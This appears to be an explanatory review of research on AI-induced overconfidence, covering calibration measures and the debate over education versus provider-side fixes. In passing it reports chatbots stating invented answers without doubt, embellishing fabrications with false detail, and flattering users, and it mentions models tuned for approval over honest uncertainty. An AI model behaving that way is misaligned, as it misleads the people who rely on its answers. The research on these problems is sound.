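# AI literacy education and provider-side measures as remedies for overconfidence from AI advice

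## What overconfidence from AI advice is and how it is measured

AI-induced overconfidence is a rise in people's confidence in an answer, or in their own performance, that comes from using AI and exceeds what their accuracy warrants. Someone who consults a good system may become more confident and more accurate in equal measure, which is not overconfidence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), access to AI advice raised people's confidence and lowered their accuracy on questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

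Research on overconfidence from AI advice grew out of two older lines of work. By the 1970s, psychologists were measuring how well people's confidence matches their accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Human-factors researchers studied operators who relied too much on automatic systems or ignored them when they should have heeded them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments in which an AI gives advice and a person decides became common only around 2020.

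People disagree about the remedy. Some want to educate users, because they think the error lies in human judgment. Others want AI providers to change their models and interfaces. Evaluating either remedy requires a measure of success, and a drop in people's trust in AI is a poor one.

### Three errors under one name

In this field, "overconfidence" can mean overrating the AI's reliability, being too sure of a particular answer, or overrating one's own performance or ability. These mistakes often occur together, but each can occur alone.

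Three hypothetical trainees, Ruth, Omar and Ines, each answer 20 tax questions with the same AI assistant, which is right on 14 of them. Ruth overestimates the assistant, believing it is right on 18 in every 20. But she checks each answer against the statute before committing to it, so her confidence in each answer is justified and she predicts her own score correctly. Omar knows how accurate the assistant is, accepts all its answers, and correctly predicts a score of 14. But after reading its long, polished explanation for question 7, he is 95% confident in an answer that deserves 60%. Ines has the right level of confidence in the assistant and in each answer, but wrongly thinks she has learned tax law. She expects to get 14 right without help, and would get 8.

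Experimenters need a different question to detect each mistake. To find out whether people overrate the AI, they ask how likely the AI is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with the answer and explanation given by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The two models tested got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, and participants generally overestimated their accuracy. Longer explanations raised participants' estimates further but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

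To measure whether people are too certain of an answer, researchers need them to rate their confidence in the final answer they give. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of cases right unaided and 49.8% right after they saw the AI's prediction. An explanation of the prediction then made them more confident but no more accurate.

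Researchers detect overconfidence by comparing people's predicted scores with their actual ones. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues found that people working with AI gained about three points on a test and overestimated their scores by about four. People can also underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners predicted how many items they would solve on a short final test, and all five groups guessed too low on average, by half an item to one item. The group that had worked without AI underestimated itself most, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

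In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge news headlines, with no AI involved. Confidence in a specific judgment was associated with greater accuracy, while confidence in one's general abilities was associated with lower accuracy. A survey item such as "I am good at spotting AI errors" is therefore a poor substitute for asking people how confident they are in each answer.

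The distinction matters because the mistakes need different corrections. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people to classify statements as true or false while showing them an AI's probability estimate. When the AI was nearly certain, participants would have done better to follow it, but often they did not. The economists found that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own information. This overconfidence was not AI-induced, but it still made participants use the advice badly, and a lesson on the unreliability of AI would have made the problem worse.

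### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they hold with 80% confidence. The simplest measure of overconfidence compares average confidence with average accuracy.

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so someone who is 85% confident on average and gets 70% of answers right is overconfident by 15 points. A negative result means underconfidence. To show that AI caused the overconfidence, an experimenter must subtract the same figure for people who worked without AI.

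Subtracting accuracy from average confidence can miss errors that cancel out. If a person is 90% confident in half of their answers and 50% confident in the other half, and gets 70% of each half right, the subtraction gives zero even though their confidence is off by 20 points in each half. Researchers therefore also group answers by confidence level, take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. The result, called the expected calibration error, is 20 points in this example. It doesn't show whether people were overconfident or underconfident, so it can't replace the subtraction.

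A user who is 70% confident in every answer from an AI that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers are wrong. The ability to tell right advice from wrong advice is called discrimination. One way to measure it is by how often a person gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Participants tested by Steyvers and colleagues scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kind of test. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers through the text. The models in those experiments (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are now old, and the size of the gap may well have changed.

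Training can improve people's calibration with little change in their discrimination, which is their ability to tell one kind of case from another. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first practised with the correct answers, then with an AI's predictions, and finally judged cells on their own. All of them used the same highly accurate AI, but one group saw its original, rather cautious probabilities, another saw bolder probabilities that matched its true accuracy, and another saw only its verdicts. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its members had been far too sure, and their calibration error fell from about .063 to .041, where 0 is perfect, mainly because they gave probabilities close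 to 0% or 100% in under 40% of their judgments, down from almost half. They were not clearly better than the other groups at telling blasts from other cells.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Confidence and trust are attitudes, while reliance is behaviour. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that attitude and behaviour need not agree, since a person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Others rely on it to save time.

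One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Experts are prone to it too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

Many experimenters count these errors by asking people for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice, because agreement with the AI is not evidence of reliance if the person already agreed. The informative cases are those in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's advice and one of the two was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme with four outcomes.

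| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Overreliance |

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of count to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When they disagreed with an AI that was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. Underreliance was therefore much more common than overreliance. This fits poorly with the popular view that users believe whatever a machine tells them, although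 most of the systems in those datasets gave only a verdict or a probability, whereas a chatbot argues for its answer in fluent prose.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and found that researchers still have no agreed way to define or measure this. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so there is little evidence on experts. Reliance is harder to measure with chatbots because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, their output may be partly right, and a user who goes back and forth with one for half an hour never accepts or rejects its advice at a single moment. Clear counts of how often people accept or reject AI advice come from simpler tasks than those for which most people use AI.

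### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A person may accept too much wrong advice because they cannot tell it from right advice, which is a failure of discrimination, or because their acceptance threshold is low. The threshold is how convincing advice must seem before a person accepts it, and raising it reduces acceptance of both right and wrong advice. Signal detection theory, which goes back to the problem of telling real radar echoes from noise, uses a pair of formulas to separate discrimination from the threshold.

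d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination and is zero for anyone who accepts wrong advice as often as right advice, however trusting or suspicious they are. The quantity c measures the threshold and is negative for people who accept advice readily and positive for people who tend to reject it.

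Berger and colleagues use these formulas and count only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Overall, people followed the AI's advice in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. People in those studies were weak at distinguishing right advice from wrong and reluctant to change their minds.

A threshold can shift without changing the accuracy score. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others received yes-or-no recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, so they made a different mix of errors. The threshold here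 concerns evidence for a theme, not the persuasiveness of advice, but the formulas are the same. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge did not affect their thresholds.

### An example with 100 questions

An invented case shows why the difference matters for remedies. A user answers 100 questions with an AI that is right on 70 of them. The user accepts 90% of the right advice, which gives 63 correct answers, and 70% of the wrong advice, which gives 21 errors. The user works out the remaining 16 answers alone, though some may match the AI's, and gets 40% of them right, or 6.4. The total is 69.4 correct answers, slightly fewer than the 70 the user would have got by accepting all the advice. If the user's mean confidence is 85%, the user is overconfident by 85 − 69.4 = 15.6 percentage points.

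Suppose the user takes one of two lessons. Lesson A consists of stories about AI mistakes and makes the user warier of everything. Lesson B teaches the user to recognise the signs of a bad answer.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 | 69.4 |
| After lesson A | 78% | 50% | 0.77 | −0.39 | 66.8 |
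| After lesson B | 90% | 45% | 1.41 | −0.58 | 72.4 |

Lesson A lowers the user's score and hardly changes discrimination. The user accepts 15 wrong answers instead of 21, but also rejects 15.4 right answers instead of 7. Someone who measured only overreliance would count the lesson as a success. Lesson B reduces the number of wrong answers accepted even further, to 13.5, without making the user reject more right ones, and raises the score by three.

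Confidence ratings would not reveal the problem with lesson A. Suppose the lesson also lowers the user's mean confidence from 85% to 70%. Overconfidence then falls from 15.6 points to 3.2, even though the user gets more questions wrong than before.

Wariness can sometimes improve a user's results. After lesson A, the user works out 14.4 more questions alone, including 8.4 that the AI had answered correctly. The user's score rises only if they get more than about 58% of those 14.4 questions right, as an expert might. At 40%, it falls. The benefit of lesson B also depends on the user's own knowledge. Someone who could never find the right answer alone would gain nothing from spotting a wrong one, except the chance to say "I don't know" or ask somebody else. A trial that reports only a fall in trust or in acceptance therefore has not shown that anyone's judgment improved.

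### User-side and provider-side measures

User-side remedies change what users know or do. The usual example is a course in AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and having the skill to use and check them. Such a course might teach that a chatbot's explanation can sound convincing but misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

A provider-side measure is a change to the model or its interface, made by the company that develops the model or offers it to users. Steyvers and colleagues tested one. They had models phrase their answers with varying degrees of certainty, then selected the cases in which the phrasing matched the model's internal probability, for example "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In those cases, participants' confidence followed the AI's true accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect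 ones. Their final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most participants knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a good one.

Ibrahim and colleagues sort remedies into changes to the model, to the surrounding system and to the user. Provider-side measures cover the first two. Cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they see or accept advice, is a borderline case because it acts on the user's thinking habits. It counts as provider-side because users normally cannot add the step to someone else's product.

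Both provider-side measures and education can work like Lesson A or Lesson B. A provider can print the same warning under every answer, and a teacher can tell a class never to trust a chatbot. Neither indicates which answers are wrong, so they can directly do no more than raise the threshold. To discriminate better between good answers and bad ones, the user needs either a signal of doubt that appears when the model is likely to be wrong or enough knowledge of the subject to notice the mistake.

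## The argument that education is the remedy

People who favor education as the remedy for overconfidence from AI advice seldom state the full argument. Psychologists diagnose the problem, teachers offer a method for addressing it, and journalists express pessimism about AI companies. The combined argument has four premises.

1. The overconfidence arises in human judgment and would survive better models.
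2. Teaching can correct it.
3. Providers lack sufficient reason to correct it.
4. Public education can reach enough people soon enough.

Therefore, education policy should carry the main burden.

### Who defends which part

Marcoccia and colleagues end their paper with a claim close to premise 1, that human judgment may depend less on more accurate AI than on people's readiness to recognise the limits of what they know. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, one of them, Valerio Capraro, worries most about children, who grow up with these systems before they have learned to think critically. However, the researchers do not prescribe education, and they leave open whether lessons on how models fail would make people say "I don't know" more often. The problem may outlast today's models because, according to Ibrahim and colleagues,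 AI output becomes more convincing as AI improves, which makes the remaining errors harder to detect.

Journalists have argued for premise 3. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* covers a study whose researchers urged developers to make chatbots refuse complex questions. The article considers this unlikely because a chatbot that admitted ignorance more often would seem less valuable and earn less. In a commentary for the Boston radio station WBUR (2026), Joelle Renstrom calls changes by the companies the obvious but unlikely answer.

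An opinion piece in Education Week (2025) comes nearest to making the whole argument. It argues that companies discourage their chatbots from expressing uncertainty, that nobody should wait for them to stop, and that educators can act now because they already know how to teach good thinking and research.

### What would refute each premise

| Premise | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The overconfidence arises in human judgment and would survive better models | The same users lose it when only the model or its wording changes, or it disappears as models become more accurate |
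| Teaching can correct it | In randomised trials, taught people's confidence matches their accuracy no better than untaught people's, or they simply reject more advice of every kind |
| Providers lack sufficient reason to correct it | Without legal pressure, providers make effective changes even at some cost to themselves, or customers prefer models that admit doubt |
| Education can reach enough people soon enough | Effective courses need more time than schools have, miss adults who already use AI, or wear off faster than anyone can repeat them |

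Premise 1 is harder to test than it seems because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose people accept every answer an AI gives and are 90% confident in each, whatever its quality. If the AI is right 65% of the time, they are overconfident by 25 points. With a better model that is right 88% of the time, they are overconfident by only two points, even though their judgment has not improved. A defender of premise 1 must therefore show that confidence rises with accuracy, or that people ask better models harder questions. The defender could also point out that users are still 90% sure of each wrong answer, but that concerns discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than average overconfidence.

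### Proposals for teaching

In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026), who teaches courses on using AI, proposes giving learners manageable doses of AI failure. The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who argued in 1961 that people resist persuasion better after meeting a weakened version of the opposing arguments. Learners start out enthusiastic and trusting. Then the AI fails in a way that has consequences for them, for example by inventing a citation. Their frustration leads them to form the habit of deciding, case by case, whether to accept an answer, check it or pass the question to an expert. Komissarov argues that lectures cannot replace this experience, because students who have only heard that chatbots invent facts will be less resistant than students who have been fooled by one.

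Komissarov taught 57 students this way in autumn 2025. One experienced programmer let the AI design an entire application, which then produced wrong results in a live demonstration without any error message. The student called this humiliating, and afterwards designed the structure of programs unaided and used the AI only for individual functions. Another student asked an AI about a statistical method and got lavish praise, but a classmate immediately saw a basic flaw. From then on, the student always asked the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

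The course had no control group, and Komissarov calls the approach untested for AI. Komissarov says a proper trial would randomly assign students to this teaching, to lectures alone or to no teaching. After a delay, it would measure how they actually used AI and whether resistance to one kind of failure carried over to others. It should also measure how much correct advice the students reject, because humiliation may just make them warier of all advice.

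Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, propose teaching people how AI systems work. They define calibrated trust as confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. They reason that this requires a fairly accurate mental picture of the system, and that people without one rely on superficial cues. They conclude that calibrated trust is "fundamentally a learning problem" and that schools should make it an explicit goal. They think better engineering alone is not enough, because people who do not understand a perfectly safe system will either accept it blindly or reject it. This example is odd, since blindly accepting a perfectly safe system does little harm.

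In their sample lesson, pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a tree diagram and finally write them as a program. At each stage they can use a ready-made version, then modify it, then make their own. A pupil who has done this should see an error as the result of particular data or design choices, and so have some idea of when to expect another.

The three computer scientists acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether these lessons calibrate trust. Some of the research they build on also addresses the opposite problem, underreliance. They cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but were more willing to use an imperfect one if they could adjust its output slightly. A pupil who knows exactly why a decision tree classified a bat as a bird may also be no better at noticing that a chatbot has invented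 a date.

*The Illusion of Friendship* (Islam, 2026) is mainly about emotional attachment to chatbots but also covers misplaced trust in their output. Islam calls education a necessary first line of defence and would start it in early primary school, before children come to think of chatbots as people. The proposal is modelled on cybersecurity training, which has made computer users less likely to fall for fraudulent emails.

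### The case for changing the AI, or for doing both

Islam also argues that education is not enough because informed users still make mistakes. They have the usual cognitive biases, they are short of time, and their organisations may give them reasons to rely on AI too much. Islam imagines a junior policy analyst who drafts a briefing on immigration with ChatGPT, barely checks it because of a deadline, and passes invented facts to decision-makers. Even if a course had taught the analyst that chatbots invent facts, the deadline would still have limited the time for checking.

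In *The Metacognition Paradox*, Forshaw (2026), of Harvard's school of education, argues that metacognition, a person's monitoring of their own knowledge and performance, depends on triggers such as an explicit prompt, time set aside for it or an emotional signal. AI agents that go straight to an answer remove those triggers when the user most needs to monitor the work. Forshaw therefore proposes principles for designing AI tools that prompt people to think. If Forshaw is right, someone could learn to monitor their own thinking and still fail to do so with a chatbot, because nothing prompts them to.

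Knowledge of AI might even increase overconfidence. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study in which ChatGPT users who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated their performance more. People can consider themselves AI-literate without having taken a good course, so the finding challenges premise 2 but doesn't refute it.

Others object on moral grounds that responsibility should not pass from companies to individuals. The provider decides how confident an answer sounds and has information that the user lacks, such as the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured. A principle in the economics of accident law places the duty to prevent harm on whoever can do so at the lowest cost, which here may well be the provider. Defenders of user responsibility can reply that only the user knows what the answer is for,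 and that a mistake matters far more in a contract than in a birthday poem, to use Komissarov's examples. Islam divides responsibility among users, designers and institutions, and points to medicine, where doctors remain responsible for a diagnosis even when software informed it.

Ibrahim and colleagues want action at all three levels at which they find causes of overreliance.

| Level | What encourages overreliance | What could change |
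|---|---|---|
| Model | Assertive wording, flattery, human-like language | Training that rewards honest expressions of uncertainty instead of unwarranted certainty |
| System | No sign of how reliable an answer is, nothing to slow the user down | Statements of the model's limits, an extra click before important decisions, fewer human-like touches such as typing indicators |
| User | Little time or expertise, cognitive biases | Lessons on how AI works and fails, plain summaries of how well a model performs |

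They argue that education may bring diminishing returns if the systems themselves encourage overreliance. Komissarov also thinks that neither kind of measure is enough, because some users will seek flattery from a well-designed system and educated users will still meet systems that developers have optimised for short-term approval. A supporter of the education argument can accept all this, because the argument concludes only that education should be the main remedy. The disagreement is about how to divide a budget between the two kinds of measure, which agreeing that both are needed does not settle.

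### Gaps in the logic

Even if providers have too little reason to reduce overconfidence, schools may not have to do it, because governments can give providers more reason through regulation or liability. The argument for education therefore needs the further premise that regulation would fail or work less well than teaching. It is not obvious why a government that can rewrite curricula and retrain teachers could not regulate a few large companies. One possible reason is that, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, regulators cannot apply rules effectively without precise measures of overreliance. But education ministries would need the same measures to find out whether their courses worked.

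Whether the fault lies in human judgment also matters less than it seems. Drivers misjudge speed and brake too late, and carmakers responded to these failings with seat belts, which protect even drivers who know nothing about road safety. However, many drivers didn't wear them until laws and campaigns changed their habits, so the example supports a combination of measures better than it supports design alone.

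People can also learn calibration from how an AI presents its advice. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices became better calibrated just by watching an AI's cautious probabilities, with no instruction. So even if calibrated trust is a learning problem, people need not learn it in a classroom. However, the same paper cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI's probabilities were more extreme, because they trusted it more. The display that most improves people's calibration may therefore not be the one that most improves their immediate decisions.

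Poor judgment may also have nothing to do with ignorance. In some of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. With these incentives, they consulted the AI less often when they had the choice and got more answers right, though they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. The researchers conclude that AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their ability to use it. If so, rewarding accuracy at work might improve judgment more than education would. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also identifies incentives as a cause of overreliance, but warns that badly designed ones can make decisions worse.

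The argument also requires a single kind of teaching that is both effective and easy to spread, so showing that short videos are cheap and that long courses work would not be enough. Komissarov cites a YouTube campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million users, for roughly five cents a view. At that price, showing one video to the 800 million people who use ChatGPT each week would cost $40 million. Komissarov also notes that inoculation against misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a booster. Showing the video that often would take 28 showings a year and cost about $1.1 billion, which governments could afford between them. But Komissarov suspects that resistance to AI errors takes longer and deeper engagement than a short video provides. The lessons that Haritz and colleagues recommend are more demanding still, and schools rarely teach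 that way. In a review they cite, 69 of 89 school activities on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only had pupils use a model without changing how it worked.

Premises 2 and 3 are also in tension, because the more pessimistic someone is about providers, the more they must expect of teaching. If providers profit from answers that sound more certain than they should, they may keep making their models more persuasive, and what people learned about earlier chatbots may not protect them from newer ones.

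Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that education works better than other remedies. For example, a course that reduces overconfidence by 10 points but reaches a fifth of users would lower the average by 2 points, while an interface change that reduces it by 3 points for everyone would lower the average by 3. If the course reached two fifths of users, it would lower the average by 4 points, more than the interface change.

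## Whether the error starts with the user or with the model

Premise 1 of the argument for education is that overconfidence from AI advice arises in human judgment and would survive better models. An experimenter can test this by changing either the user's side or the model's side and keeping the other fixed. If people judge the same behaviour differently when they think it comes from a machine, the difference comes from them. If the same people become more confident when only the output changes, the model contributed. The best-known experiments instead compare people who can consult an AI with people who cannot, so they measure the joint effect of user and model.

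### Wrong advice about films

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people in all. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants typed their answers and could always decline, and the researchers counted blanks and replies such as "I don't know" as judgment suspension. They chose details that online text rarely mentions so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers. If the AI had been reliable, a drop in "I don't know" replies could have meant only that people were sensibly following good advice.

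In Study 1a, participants could query the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. From Study 1b onwards, they saw one of three stored answers instead. Study 2 added confidence ratings and, for half of the participants, the small payments and penalties described earlier. The ratings might have encouraged guessing, and Study 3 dropped them. It also repeated the payment rule with every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in search engines.

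| Study (participants) | Payment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
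| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, and paid participants averaged 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

The paper's abstract combines figures from two different groups when it reports that people with AI were right about a third as often while their confidence nearly doubled. Headlines repeated both figures. The accuracy figure comes from unpaid participants, whose confidence rose to more than two and a half times its level without AI. Confidence nearly doubled only among paid participants, whose accuracy in Study 2 fell by about half.

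Study 2 measured confidence and accuracy in the same people, so overconfidence can be estimated directly by subtracting accuracy from confidence. The difference was 2 points without AI and 66 with it for unpaid participants, and 4 and 56 for paid ones. These figures are rough because the confidence scale was not a probability scale, but the increase is far too large to be explained by that.

Unpaid groups given stored answers seem to have done little except copy them. Under the researchers' marking scheme, one of the three stored answers about the colour of a turtle was acceptable, and one about the football uniform was half right. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, and these groups scored between 7% and 11%. People without AI did much better, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers that participants would have given by themselves.

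Payment helped a little. With it, participants asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions rather than 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 rather than 5.3 in Study 3. When AI was available, payment raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points in all three studies. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often and that AI would weaken this effect, but they did not find the weakening in any of the studies.

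The researchers suggest that a fluent answer makes people readier to decide they know enough to reply, which would be a fault in the user's judgment. But the model contributed too. Its stored answers never expressed doubt, and some added details to support something the model had made up. One gave Agatha of *The Grand Budapest Hotel* "finger waves" and added that the style was popular in the 1930s. No group saw the same answers with an admission of doubt, or from a person instead of the model. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the error came from people's deference and how much from the way the model presented its answers.

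They also leave open what happens when the AI is usually right, which the researchers call the main untested condition. In July 2026 the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three gave wrong answers about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the other five questions. Someone who stopped saying "I don't know" because of those models would mostly have been justified.

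Differences in study design may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Berger and colleagues. Their participants had already committed to an answer when an AI disagreed, and they usually stuck to it. Here, people could consult the AI before thinking about the questions, and few knew the answers.

### Right and wrong advice on the same puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied the AI's accuracy in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The survey included a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some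 puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. Participants could choose whether to use it.

In Study 1, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Accuracy thus rose by 25 points or fell by 14 (the abstract says 15). Participants rated their confidence once, at the end. Those with access reported 77.0% and those without reported 65.3%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

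When the advice was wrong, participants across all three studies accepted it in 73.2% of cases, the figure given in Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* (2026). The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives 80%, which is the rounded result from Study 1 alone (79.8%). In the combined data, participants rejected the wrong advice and answered correctly in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in the remaining 7.1%.

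Both figures count only puzzles on which participants opened the chat, about half of them in Study 1. Participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles for which it was set up to give one. Even that overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that tempts people anyway, and participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before the advice, so we can't tell who changed their mind. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

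Participants' confidence hardly varied with the quality of the advice. In Study 1, those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, averaging 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it was not. Whether the advice was right or wrong made no clear difference. Still, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being correct.

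Study 2 gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the deadline lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% with right advice and from 20.4% to 12.1% with wrong advice. Right advice therefore offset much of the harm from rushing. In that study, the deadline did not clearly change how often people followed wrong advice. But across the three studies, people under time pressure rejected wrong advice and then solved the puzzle in only 6% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than people without time pressure.

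In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%. Applying the formulas of signal detection theory to these rates gives a rise in discrimination (d′) from about 0.3 to 1.2 and a smaller change in the acceptance threshold (c), from −1.0 to −0.8. These participants got better at telling right advice from wrong, whereas the user in the invented example only became warier of all advice after Lesson A.

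Some of that improvement probably came from thinking harder about the puzzles, not from judging AI better. Without the chatbot, the same participants solved 64.2% of puzzles, compared with 42.4% in the control group, and someone who has worked out the answer can easily see that the advice is wrong. Even so, these participants solved only 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, well below their score without it. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so the experiment does not show which one helped.

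The same chatbot also misled some people more than others, which suggests that the error starts with the user. In Study 1, compared with the average participant, those whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about three and a half times the odds of following wrong advice, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. These are correlations, so they do not prove that lowering someone's trust would protect them. Shaw and Nave blame both the user and the model. They think fluent, confident output makes people scrutinise it less, and they describe the problem as a challenge for both design and education.

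### The same choices from a person and a machine

Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran a cleaner test of users' preconceptions in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In most of their seven experiments, participants watched an agent make a series of choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. The agent was labelled as another person, a robot or a computer algorithm, but the same procedure generated its behaviour in every case. Participants saw only the choices and how long each took, with no text, so fluent wording could not make a machine seem more confident.

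People still thought the machine was more confident. In the first experiment, they rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. In the second, with faster and more regular responses, the ratings were 64 and 52. They rated an "algorithm" with no picture at 57 and a person at 48. The gap shrank to 63 against 59 when the task was to say which of two countries had more inhabitants, and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

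The exception suggested that people were applying their beliefs about what machines are good at, and the last experiment tested this directly. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Then the researchers set the accuracy of both to 65%. Participants rated the algorithm with the better record as more confident, at 59 compared with 55 for the other.

Such beliefs also affect behaviour. In another of the experiments, 52 participants made a choice and could change it after hearing advice. When the advice contradicted their choice, their odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm as from a person, although both advisers were equally accurate.

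These experiments show that part of the error starts with users, but not how much. They measure how sure the machine seems to users rather than how sure users become. The gap was 4 to 12 points in the tasks where it appeared, and it narrowed as participants watched the agents work. Participants reasonably expected software to be better than people at spotting faint patterns and no better at reading faces. Their mistake was to keep applying that expectation to a machine that did not meet it. Colombatto and Fleming suggest telling people how accurate the system is overall, which is a provider-side remedy for an error that starts with the user.

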